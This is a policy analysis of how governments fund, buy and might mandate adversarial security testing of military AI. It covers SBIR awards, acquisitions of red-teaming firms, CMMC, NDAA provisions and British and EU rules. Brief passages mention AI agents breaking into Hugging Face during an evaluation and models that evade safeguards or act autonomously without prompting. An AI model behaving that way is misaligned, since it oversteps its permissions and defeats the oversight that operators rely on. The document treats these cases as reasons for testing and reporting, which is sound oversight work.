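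But an agency that wants attack testing may have to ask for it, as the AFWERX awards suggest. It may then have to choose between a topic that helps build a commercial market and one that gets it the test it needs. A less specific conventional topic could be a compromise, since winners of such topics in the study produced more and better patents than winners of the narrowest ones. For example, the Air Force could ask for ways to make the AI in an aircraft fail and let firms decide whether to attack its camera, its training data or its navigation.

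A firm can tell little from a topic's label about how much freedom it has. GAO found that more than a third of the solicitations that three agencies labelled conventional were as broad as those that other agencies labelled open. It recommended that the Small Business Administration (SBA) define the terms, and the SBA agreed.

Public funding is least effective at getting tools purchased. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) found that firms with DoD awards received more than four dollars in other DoD money for every dollar from the programmes. The committee traced most of that money to further research and "rarely found evidence of direct procurement". A firm's later research contracts can keep its engineers employed for years without any testing office receiving a tool.

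The ratio is also an average, so it can be high even if most awards lead to no further DoD work. If ten firms receive $1 million each, and one later wins $40 million in DoD contracts while the other nine win none, the ratio is four to one. Nor does the ratio show that the awards caused the later spending, because the successful firm might have won its contracts without the programme.

There may be more purchases than the public record shows. DoD has no systematic way of tracking Phase III contracts, as the National Academies point out, and a small firm's technology often reaches the military through a larger contractor. For example, a drone manufacturer might pay a small firm to attack the drone's classifier before delivery, and the firm might never appear in public contract data. That would be a real sale, but the manufacturer would have chosen and paid its own tester, so DoD would still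 have reason to want a second one.

Cost is another obstacle. The review cites an estimate that it takes about $20 million and five years to get even a component from early laboratory work to a prototype tested in realistic conditions. Software usually costs less, but attacks go out of date, so an agency that doesn't pay for a subscription or a team after the award ends will be left with a report on attacks that worked on an earlier model.

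### Firms that live on awards

A firm that cannot sell its product can apply for another award. In 1992, Congress's auditors suggested that frequent winners brought fewer products to market than other firms. Howell and colleagues found that the only apparent benefit of winning a conventional Air Force award was a better chance of winning more SBIR money.

The problem involves few firms. According to the National Academies, 5,542 firms won DoD Phase I awards between fiscal years 2012 and 2023, and 55% of them won exactly one. Only 17 won more than 100. Firms that met Congress's definition of "experienced", which starts at more than 50 Phase I awards in five years, took 13% of all Phase I awards. At the Air Force, their share fell from 12.7% to 6.4% over the period, and the National Academies committee links this decline to open topics.

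Between 2012 and 2018, these firms turned about 60% of their Phase I projects into Phase II projects, compared with 45–50% for other firms, and they were more likely to win procurement contracts or private finance. The committee therefore wants Congress to loosen the restrictions on them.

This seems to contradict Howell, who found in the energy data that each earlier award reduced the effect of the next one on cited patents by about 20%. Both can be right, because a company that has won 60 awards may well have an impressive record from being very good at military research, but a 61st award will probably change its course less than a first award would change a newcomer's. An agency that needs a difficult attack on a radar next year could sensibly hire the veteran, but one that wants to increase the number of testers should favour the newcomer.

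### How strong the evidence is

The claims that people make for these awards range from measured effects to advertising:

| Claimed effect | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small first awards help new firms raise venture capital | Shown | Two comparisons of near misses, at the Department of Energy and in Air Force open topics |
| Open awards lead to more DoD contracts | Shown for Air Force applicants | The contracts may be for other products |
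| AI assurance firms benefit in the same way | Plausible | Neither study separates them from other firms |
| Awards increase the total number of AI testers | Plausible but doubtful | Winners may take investment from rivals |
| Larger Phase II awards make firms grow | Not shown | Neither study found such an effect |
| An award makes military AI secure | Vendors' claim | Company announcements contain no test results |

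The row on Phase II matters because several of the known AI security awards are Direct-to-Phase II contracts worth about $1.25 million. The null results don't fully apply to these contracts, because most firms in the studies already had a Phase I award when they applied for Phase II, while a Direct-to-Phase II contract may be a firm's first contact with the Air Force. Still, nobody has shown that these larger contracts have the same effects on a company as the $50,000 awards.

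An example of the last row is HiddenLayer's chief executive saying that the company's 2023 contract would "ensure that our military's use of next-generation technology is secure". No detection tool could guarantee that, and the chief executive said this at the start of the work.

### Who has been buying the testers

Private buyers have changed this market faster than public awards have. Since 2024, large security companies and one AI developer have agreed to buy at least six firms that sold red-teaming tools, usually alongside defences:

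| Announced | Firm | Buyer | Price in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | None |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | None |
| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million |
| September 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | None |
| November 2025 | SPLX | Zscaler | None |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI | None |

CalypsoAI's sale price alone was nearly 60 times the combined value of HiddenLayer's two announced awards. The prospect of such a sale gives founders a far bigger incentive to start a testing company than an AFWERX contract does. Awards may raise these prices a little. Howell and colleagues found that winning an open award increased the price buyers paid for firms by roughly 20%, though it had no statistically significant effect on whether a firm was bought.

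A firm bought by a company the size of Cisco can no longer compete for new Phase I or Phase II awards, because the 500-employee limit includes the parent's staff. It can still receive Phase III contracts, which have no size limit, and the National Academies note that the right to receive one without a new competition can pass to a successor company. A large security company could therefore buy a start-up that once did a $75,000 study and, if an agency agreed, sell the resulting product to DoD without having to compete for the contract. This keeps the technology available to the government but gives a large firm an advantage meant for small ones.

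An acquisition's effect on a testing company's independence depends on what else the acquirer sells. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, F5, Check Point and Zscaler sell products that block attacks, so their testers have a reason to look hard for weaknesses, especially those the parent company's products can fix. Weaknesses that call for retraining the model or removing its permissions don't lead to such sales. An agency can reduce this problem by buying the test and the remedy from different companies.

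OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a more direct conflict of interest. If an office used Promptfoo to compare the OpenAI product that DoD has approved for unclassified work with a competitor's, it would be judging a supplier with software that the supplier owns. Whoever maintains the tool decides which attacks to add first and how the automated judge scores the answers. Outsiders can check Promptfoo's open-source code for obvious bias, and OpenAI has a strong interest in finding its own models' faults. Even so, the office should at least choose its own attacks, use a judge from neither company and repeat the comparison with a second tool.

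Conflicts of interest can also arise without a takeover. Microsoft's venture fund was one of the two lead investors in HiddenLayer's $50 million funding round. A minority stake gives an AI company much less influence than ownership does, but an agency checking a tester for conflicts should ask about the tester's investors as well as its parent company.

Six takeovers leave six fewer independent suppliers, but they don't necessarily reduce testing. The large acquirers already have government contracts and security approvals that a start-up might need years to obtain, so their customers may get the tools sooner. Founders and engineers who leave after a sale may also start new firms. The risk is greatest for agencies that need an outsider with unusual skills, because a security company that sells to thousands of offices has little reason to keep a team that can attack one kind of drone.

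### Britain's more direct approach

The British government treats AI assurance as an industry to be developed in its own right. In 2024 it estimated that 524 firms in the country supplied AI assurance and together added about £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of them specialised in assurance, and most of the others, such as consultancies and AI developers, offered it alongside other work. In September 2025 the government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of assessing AI systems, and planned to open the first round in spring 2026.

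It announced the fund in a plan for the whole profession, which also covers the skills assessors need, a possible route to professional certification, and the information AI companies should give assessors. Buyers who cannot tell a good tester from a bad one will tend to choose the cheaper one, and a better tool does not help its inventor much if buyers cannot recognise it. The plan's other measures address this problem, which money for prototypes cannot solve.

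Britain pays for security research separately. The government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million. The laboratory brings together intelligence and defence bodies, universities and companies to study how AI changes the threats to national security, including attacks on AI systems themselves. Its purpose is closer to that of DARPA's research than to that of an AFWERX award, since it aims first to produce knowledge and trained researchers. Testing firms could eventually gain staff and ideas from this work, but it is not evidence of a growing market.

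The assurance fund is small, at about five times the value of HiddenLayer's two announced AFWERX awards and about 1% of what the government believes the British industry adds to the economy each year. It could still be effective, because the American studies found the largest effects from small first awards. It would be more likely to succeed by making many small grants to new firms than by making a few large ones to established consultancies.

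Britain's fund also has no large customer that might buy the product afterwards, and such a customer may explain the Air Force's results. The energy awards helped firms raise money without one, so a grant can work just by paying for a convincing demonstration. The British fund's first round is planned for 2026, so it is too early to know whether its grants will work this way. To help find out, the government could keep the scores of all applicants, including those it rejects, and track the applicants for several years. Howell and colleagues could not use several years of Air Force scores, which had been accidentally destroyed in 2016.

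## Whether security testing should be a condition of selling AI to government

Grants can help a testing firm get started, but a legal requirement would bring it customers, because every vendor that wanted to sell an AI system to government would first need an outside tester to attack it. No general US rule requires this, and authorizing officials decide for themselves whether to require such a test.

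In July 2024 MITRE asked the next administration to require independent red-teaming of high-risk AI before executive-branch agencies acquired it and while they used it. It also wanted standards that would make red-teaming mandatory for relevant contractors. MITRE proposed that the administration survey existing red-teaming capacity and announce the coming mandates within 100 days, then direct agencies to start testing within six months. The Trump administration has instead been loosening security requirements for defence contractors.

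### The case for a condition

MITRE doesn't set out its argument step by step, but it needs something like these premises:

1. Adversaries could do serious harm by attacking AI that agencies buy.
2. Red-teaming finds weaknesses that other checks miss.
3. Without a requirement, vendors and agencies would do too little of it.
4. The right time to require it is before the sale.
5. Enough competent and independent testers exist.
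6. The benefits exceed the cost and the delay.

An AI system that picks targets or orders parts can clearly cause harm, while one that helps clerks find forms can cause little. MITRE therefore limits its proposal to high-risk systems and refers readers to OMB's 2024 guidance on AI that affects people's rights or safety. That guidance, since replaced, did not cover national security systems, so a mandate for DoD would need its own definition of high risk. It is fairly clear that red-teaming finds weaknesses that vulnerability scans miss.

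The most important claim is that too little testing would happen voluntarily, and there is a good economic argument for it. The vendor pays for a test, but the agency suffers most of the harm if the product fails. The agency also can't easily see how secure a product is, so a careful vendor has trouble charging more and may lose to a cheaper rival. Large AI developers do red-team their models, partly because public failures embarrass them, but they look for problems that matter to all their customers. Only the Army has much reason to find out, for example, whether a junior clerk can read a restricted supply report.

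Deciding when to test is harder. An agency has the most leverage before it buys, but at that point the tester can attack only the product the vendor ships. The logistics office's assistant doesn't exist until the office connects a model to its own folders, and the vendor may replace the model a few months later, so a test before the sale is not enough. MITRE partly recognises this when it writes that red-teaming and repairs make a system "safer" in the areas the testers investigated, but not "safe".

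The most doubtful premise of a testing requirement is that there are enough testers. MITRE evidently did not know how much testing capacity existed, since it proposed to find out in the first 100 days. Its timetable would then have left agencies a few months to hire people with rare skills.

MITRE also left out the cost of testing, stating in an endnote that the memo would not address resources and funding. A rough calculation suggests which systems would justify that cost. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and delays a system by four weeks, and the agency loses $50,000 in benefits each week, for a total of $300,000. If 5% of systems have a flaw that an enemy would exploit, and the red team finds half of these flaws in time to fix them, the test prevents a loss in 2.5% of cases. It pays for itself if the average loss would exceed $300,000 / 0.025, or $12 million.

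These numbers are invented, but the calculation is unlikely to justify testing everything. An attacker might well cause $12 million of damage by hiding a shortage of spare parts before a deployment, but not by making a form-finding tool return the wrong form. The delay matters as much as the fee. If the test took eight weeks, the break-even loss would rise to $20 million.

### The case against

The administration has not answered MITRE directly, but its statements on AI adoption and contractors' cybersecurity amount to an argument against making security testing a condition of sale. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January 2026 memo on AI strategy in which Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". President Trump's national security memorandum of June gave agencies 120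 days to update their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models. Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* (2026) summarises a DoD memo of 14 September, which says that DoD "must buy faster, simpler, and more competitively".

Delaying AI tools for security testing does put people at risk. If a tool helps analysts find missile launchers sooner, soldiers are in more danger while they wait six months for it. AI models also go out of date so quickly that a slow test might approve one just as its developer retires it.

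A mandate could also hurt small firms and might drive out some of those that sell AI defences. The Small Business Administration (SBA) estimated that outside certification of a contractor's network, which is a different check from AI security testing, could cost a small firm about $593,800. That is 48% of a typical $1.25 million AFWERX award but only 0.3% of a $200 million contract with a large AI developer. The government would get a certificate in return, but DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, doubts the value of certificates. She said in September that "compliance doesn't equal security," according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

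Speed is a good reason to oppose slow tests but a much weaker reason to oppose quick ones. A team could spend two weeks attacking a chatbot while other staff prepared its authorization package, so the test might add no delay. A successful attack can also cause delay, because an office may have to switch the system off while somebody repairs it. Hegseth's comparison of risks is also too general, since it may be right for a tool that drafts memos but wrong for one that identifies targets.

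The objection about small firms is a good reason for the government to pay for the test. An executive order of April 2026 made fixed-price contracts the government's preferred type. If a fixed price includes testing, every extra week of testing reduces the vendor's profit. An agency that buys the test separately removes the vendor's incentive to cut testing short, and can choose the tester itself.

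Davies is right that a firm can comply with a standard and still be insecure, but her point applies at least as well to self-assessment, which DoD has kept. A successful attack is better evidence than a completed checklist because it demonstrates a real weakness. However, a compulsory test could itself become a checklist, with vendors running the same prompts every year and reporting high coverage scores.

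DoD is open to some outside checks. Its September memo directs officials to accept an independent accounting firm's certification of a contractor's business systems in place of DoD's own review. DoD seems to object mainly to checks that only government customers demand. An AI security test that banks and hospitals also accepted would probably meet less resistance.

### CMMC as a test case

DoD has already tried to make security a condition of sale with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A contractor cannot win a contract unless its network has the CMMC level the contract specifies. DoD created the programme partly because contractors had been vouching for their own security, sometimes inaccurately.

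| Level | Information on the network | Requirements | Assessor | Status since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract details | 15 basic safeguards | The firm itself | In force |
| 2, self-assessed | Some controlled unclassified information | 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 | The firm itself | In force |
| 2, certified | Other controlled unclassified information | The same 110 | An accredited outside company | Suspended |
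| 3 | Information in the most sensitive unclassified programmes | The 110 and 24 more | DoD's own assessors | Suspended |

The programme started slowly. According to the Federal Register (2024), an interim rule took effect in November 2020 with a five-year phase-in, but DoD received about 750 comments and began an internal review in March 2021. It issued a revised programme rule in October 2024. Phase I, which relied mainly on self-assessment, began in November 2025. Phase II was due to start on 10 November 2026 and would have required outside assessors for many more contracts.

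CMMC had too few third-party assessors. Host (2026) reports in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were around 100 in May and that experts thought DoD needed thousands. If each of 100 assessors completed two assessments a month, they would assess 2,400 firms a year, but DoD had expected tens of thousands of firms to need a certificate. GAO had also warned in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that external factors could impede the programme.

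DoD suspended Phase II on 13 July. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), it said compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work and set up a task force to report within 60 days. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside certification from current solicitations and contracts. Contractors still have to follow SP 800-171, protect DoD's information and report cyber incidents. DoD also kept some assessments by its own staff.

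The SBA's figures suggest that most of the cost comes from meeting the standard and would remain under the suspension. The SBA estimated $593,800 for firms that need outside certification and about $388,600, or 65% as much, for those that can assess themselves, though the two groups may not be comparable. Costs also vary widely. The head of a five-person company told a House subcommittee in November that his firm had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and the assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

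The review drew more than 1,100 written responses. Davies said that over half favoured pausing CMMC and making some kind of reform. On 3 September, about a week before the review period ended, DoD issued a binding instruction that kept the suspension in place. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that Davies had promised to publish the task force's report. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. The head of the five-person company told the subcommittee that the task force agreed with him that the most useful reform was to mark controlled information more clearly, so that fewer firms would need the expensive safeguards. Phase II was still on hold at the time of the hearing.

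DoD has not shown that outside assessment fails to improve security. Its stated reasons for the suspension were cost, burden and the shortage of assessors. DoD asked industry which controls protect information best in practice and whether self-assessments improve security (Holland & Knight, 2026). These are good questions, but DoD asked them after deciding to rely on self-assessment.

### What carries over to AI

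The clearest lesson for AI is to build testing capacity before setting a deadline. AI red-teamers are probably scarcer than network assessors, and a mandate that required more tests than they could carry out would lead to long queues or poor tests. The task force's point about marking also applies. If officials labelled every chatbot high-risk to be safe, the few good testers would waste time on low-risk tools, such as those that draft memos.

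Consistency would be a bigger problem for AI testing than it is for CMMC. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors and so has an interest in keeping them, admits that the programme needs to reduce inconsistent interpretations of its requirements. Those assessors at least have a list of 110 requirements to work from, and AI testers have nothing as specific.

Some people would rely on legal liability instead of outside testers. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe damages under the False Claims Act. On 3 November 2026 the Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, over alleged security failures. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government's allegations identified no specific data breach, so a contractor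 can be liable even without a known successful attack.

This liability gives contractors a reason to assess themselves honestly, but it works best for facts that an investigator can check. The alleged failures included missing security plans and a cloud provider that the companies had not checked against the required standard. A vendor's claim that it "red-teamed" a chatbot would be very hard to disprove unless the contract specified the version, the number of attempts and how to judge success. Liability is also slow, as the settlement came more than eight years after the alleged false claims began in 2018.

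CMMC is a poor guide to AI testing in other respects. It checks the network where a company keeps information, not the product it sells, so a contractor could hold a Level 3 certificate and sell a chatbot that anyone can hijack. A Level 2 certificate lasts three years and supports many contracts, whereas a test attack on a model covers only one version in one setting. AI testing might therefore cost less each time but be needed much more often.

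CMMC also reaches far down the supply chain. A Georgia manufacturer told the House subcommittee that firms doing specialised work such as heat treatment need its engineering drawings, which can't easily be separated or redacted. An AI requirement could apply only to the company that sells the finished system, so it would affect far fewer firms. DoD can also attack a chatbot on its own network without entering the vendor's premises, so it could arrange an independent test without charging a small firm for it. It could hardly inspect tens of thousands of company networks that way.

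Private buyers might continue some outside testing even without a mandate. In a survey by Redspin, which assesses contractors, 78.2% of respondents were continuing towards CMMC certification or already had a Level 2 certificate, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Only 23.3% of the prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase II requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin sells certification services, and firms that care about certification were probably more likely to answer. Still, large defence companies could demand similar evidence from their AI suppliers.

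### What Congress has required

Congress ordered DoD to write security rules for AI in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, but it has not made independent red-teaming a condition of sale.

| Section | What DoD must produce | Main dates | Place of adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for its AI and a review of current practice | Policy by 16 June 2026, report by 31 August 2026 | Policy must address testing and named attacks |
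| 1513 | A security framework for AI contractors | Progress update by 16 June 2026 | No explicit requirement |
| 1533 | A team and a standard way to assess AI models | Framework by June 2027, assessments by January 2028 | Depends on the framework |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is the most specific about attacks. DoD's policy must cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, tampering, data leakage and malicious code hidden in model files. It must also address standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The report to Congress must identify gaps in DoD's defences and assess the risks of AI software that staff use without permission. These duties fall on DoD, which could meet them without requiring anything of vendors.

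*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires DoD to create a risk-based framework for contractors and to change its acquisition rules, or take similar action, to make them follow it. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, insider threats and theft. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable AI systems, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

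The framework could greatly improve the security of model weights, but a company with perfectly secure weights might still sell an assistant that follows a third party's hidden instructions. Because the framework must address "adversarial tampering", it could include red-teaming, but Congress did not require this. The definition of covered technology also includes software for evaluating an AI system's trustworthiness, so a small company that builds red-teaming tools for a DoD system could have to meet the security requirements itself.

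Congress requires DoD, when setting requirements for contractors, to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefits of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues expect DoD to favour speed, given Hegseth's memo, and urge Congress to check that DoD seriously considers the dangers. Congress also told DoD to build the framework by extending existing programmes, including CMMC. DoD suspended Phase II of CMMC less than seven months later, so the framework's drafters now have to extend a programme whose future is uncertain.

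Section 1533 comes closest to a general testing regime. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it creates a team led by the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to set performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements for the models DoD uses. The team will also set guidelines for models DoD might buy. The level of assessment will depend on the risk of the final use. DoD must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

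A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, which is a poor measure of danger. GenAI.mil qualifies, but a targeting model used by 40 drone operators would not. DoD could still apply the framework to smaller systems, but the deadline would not require it to. The section also leaves CDAO in charge of assessing its own largest product. If the team adopted MITRE's principle of independence, someone outside CDAO would red-team GenAI.mil.

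The deadlines in sections 1512 and 1513 have passed. DoD must send its update and its report to congressional committees, but neither section requires it to publish them, so outsiders may not learn what it has delivered. Congress gets more regular information under section 1533, which requires DoD to brief the defence committees within 30 days of certain milestones.

Congress had not passed an NDAA for fiscal year 2027 by mid-November 2026. The House had passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up its version since a procedural vote failed that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. The drafts include provisions on buying AI, but both bills will expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, and committees under Democratic control will then start again.

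### Reporting and testing

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a different kind of condition for the largest AI suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would apply to companies with DoD AI agreements worth $100 million or more, subject to some further criteria. Within 180 days of the bill's passage, DoD would have to write rules requiring these companies to describe their security measures and who has access to their model weights.

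The companies would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would have to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete. The bill's security guidance would be voluntary.

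This rule requires a company to report weaknesses it knows about but doesn't require it to look for them. A company that never attacked its own chatbot with hidden instructions could truthfully certify every 90 days that it knew of no such weakness. A rival that tested thoroughly might file a dozen reports and look less secure. DoD could correct for this by asking companies to state how much testing they had done, by what methods and on which versions.

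The word "material" leaves companies some room to delay. If a company's engineer found a weakness on 1 March and its lawyers decided on 20 March that it was material, the company would have until 27 March to report it. Delaying would be harder if the deadline were counted from when somebody first reproduced the attack, though DoD would receive more trivial reports.

Reporting has an advantage over testing because it covers events that no tester thought to look for. A red team hired to attack an office chatbot would probably not have predicted that AI agents would break into Hugging Face during an evaluation. DoD would benefit from requiring both, because testing finds weaknesses earlier and reporting spreads knowledge of them.

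The $100 million threshold avoids most of CMMC's trouble with small firms. It would probably cover the leading AI developers, since DoD signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them in 2025. That could depend, however, on whether the final rules counted a contract's ceiling or the money spent. But because the threshold is based on a contract's size instead of its danger, a $20 million contract for drone targeting would be exempt.

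Vincent reported on 8 October that the senators had put the bill forward. Like the NDAA drafts, it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it, on its own or as part of a larger bill.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK Ministry of Defence relies on internal rules. In November 2024 it published JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that covers a system's whole life, from planning to disposal. The directive makes named senior people responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation and requires higher-level approval for riskier projects. It treats testing and security as part of this wider process. It affects suppliers mainly through their contracts, in which the ministry can require evidence or access for testers.

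This approach lets officials match the test to the use, so a targeting system can face much tougher attacks than a scheduling tool. It also relies heavily on the judgment of the project team, which wants its system approved. The American authorization system has the same weakness.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing. A model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, so the act combines the two duties that the Banks–Gillibrand bill separates. The act applies whoever the customer is, and developers can do much of the testing with their own staff.

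The act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because national security is the responsibility of the member states. The testing duty still applies to a general-purpose model that a company sells to banks, schools and armies. But EU law would not require anyone to red-team a targeting system built only for a missile. Unless a member state has its own rules, there is therefore no testing requirement for some of the systems where the case for testing is strongest.

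Even where the EU duty applies, the developer must look for large-scale risks, such as whether its model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. These tests, like the NSA's planned reviews, would not show an army whether its own assistant was easy to hijack. A testing mandate for American agencies would not show this either if it covered only the developer's model.

### A narrower condition

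Requiring security testing for every sale of AI to government would be hard to defend, because it would cost too much for low-risk tools and there are too few testers. But these objections don't justify relying on vendors' own assurances for high-risk systems. A reasonable compromise would treat the right to test a system separately from actually testing it.

Every AI contract could give the agency the right to attack the product and share its findings with other government users. This would cost vendors very little, and even a small firm could agree to it without hiring an assessor. An agency that later heard of a new kind of attack could try it immediately, without first renegotiating the terms of service.

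The agency would also have to commission an independent red team to test any high-risk system before putting it into operation. Testing after the purchase would let the team attack the system as the agency had set it up, with its real documents, permissions and connections. The agency would lose some leverage over the vendor, but it could hold back part of the payment until the vendor had fixed the serious faults. It would repeat the test after major changes to the system.

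The agency would pay for the test and set a time limit, perhaps three weeks. If the testers had not finished by then, or no qualified team was available, a senior official could approve the system by signing a waiver listing what had not been tested. In a war, an official might reasonably sign one for a drone that troops needed the next day. DoD could start with a few systems, such as those that select targets or place orders automatically, and extend the requirement as more testers became available.
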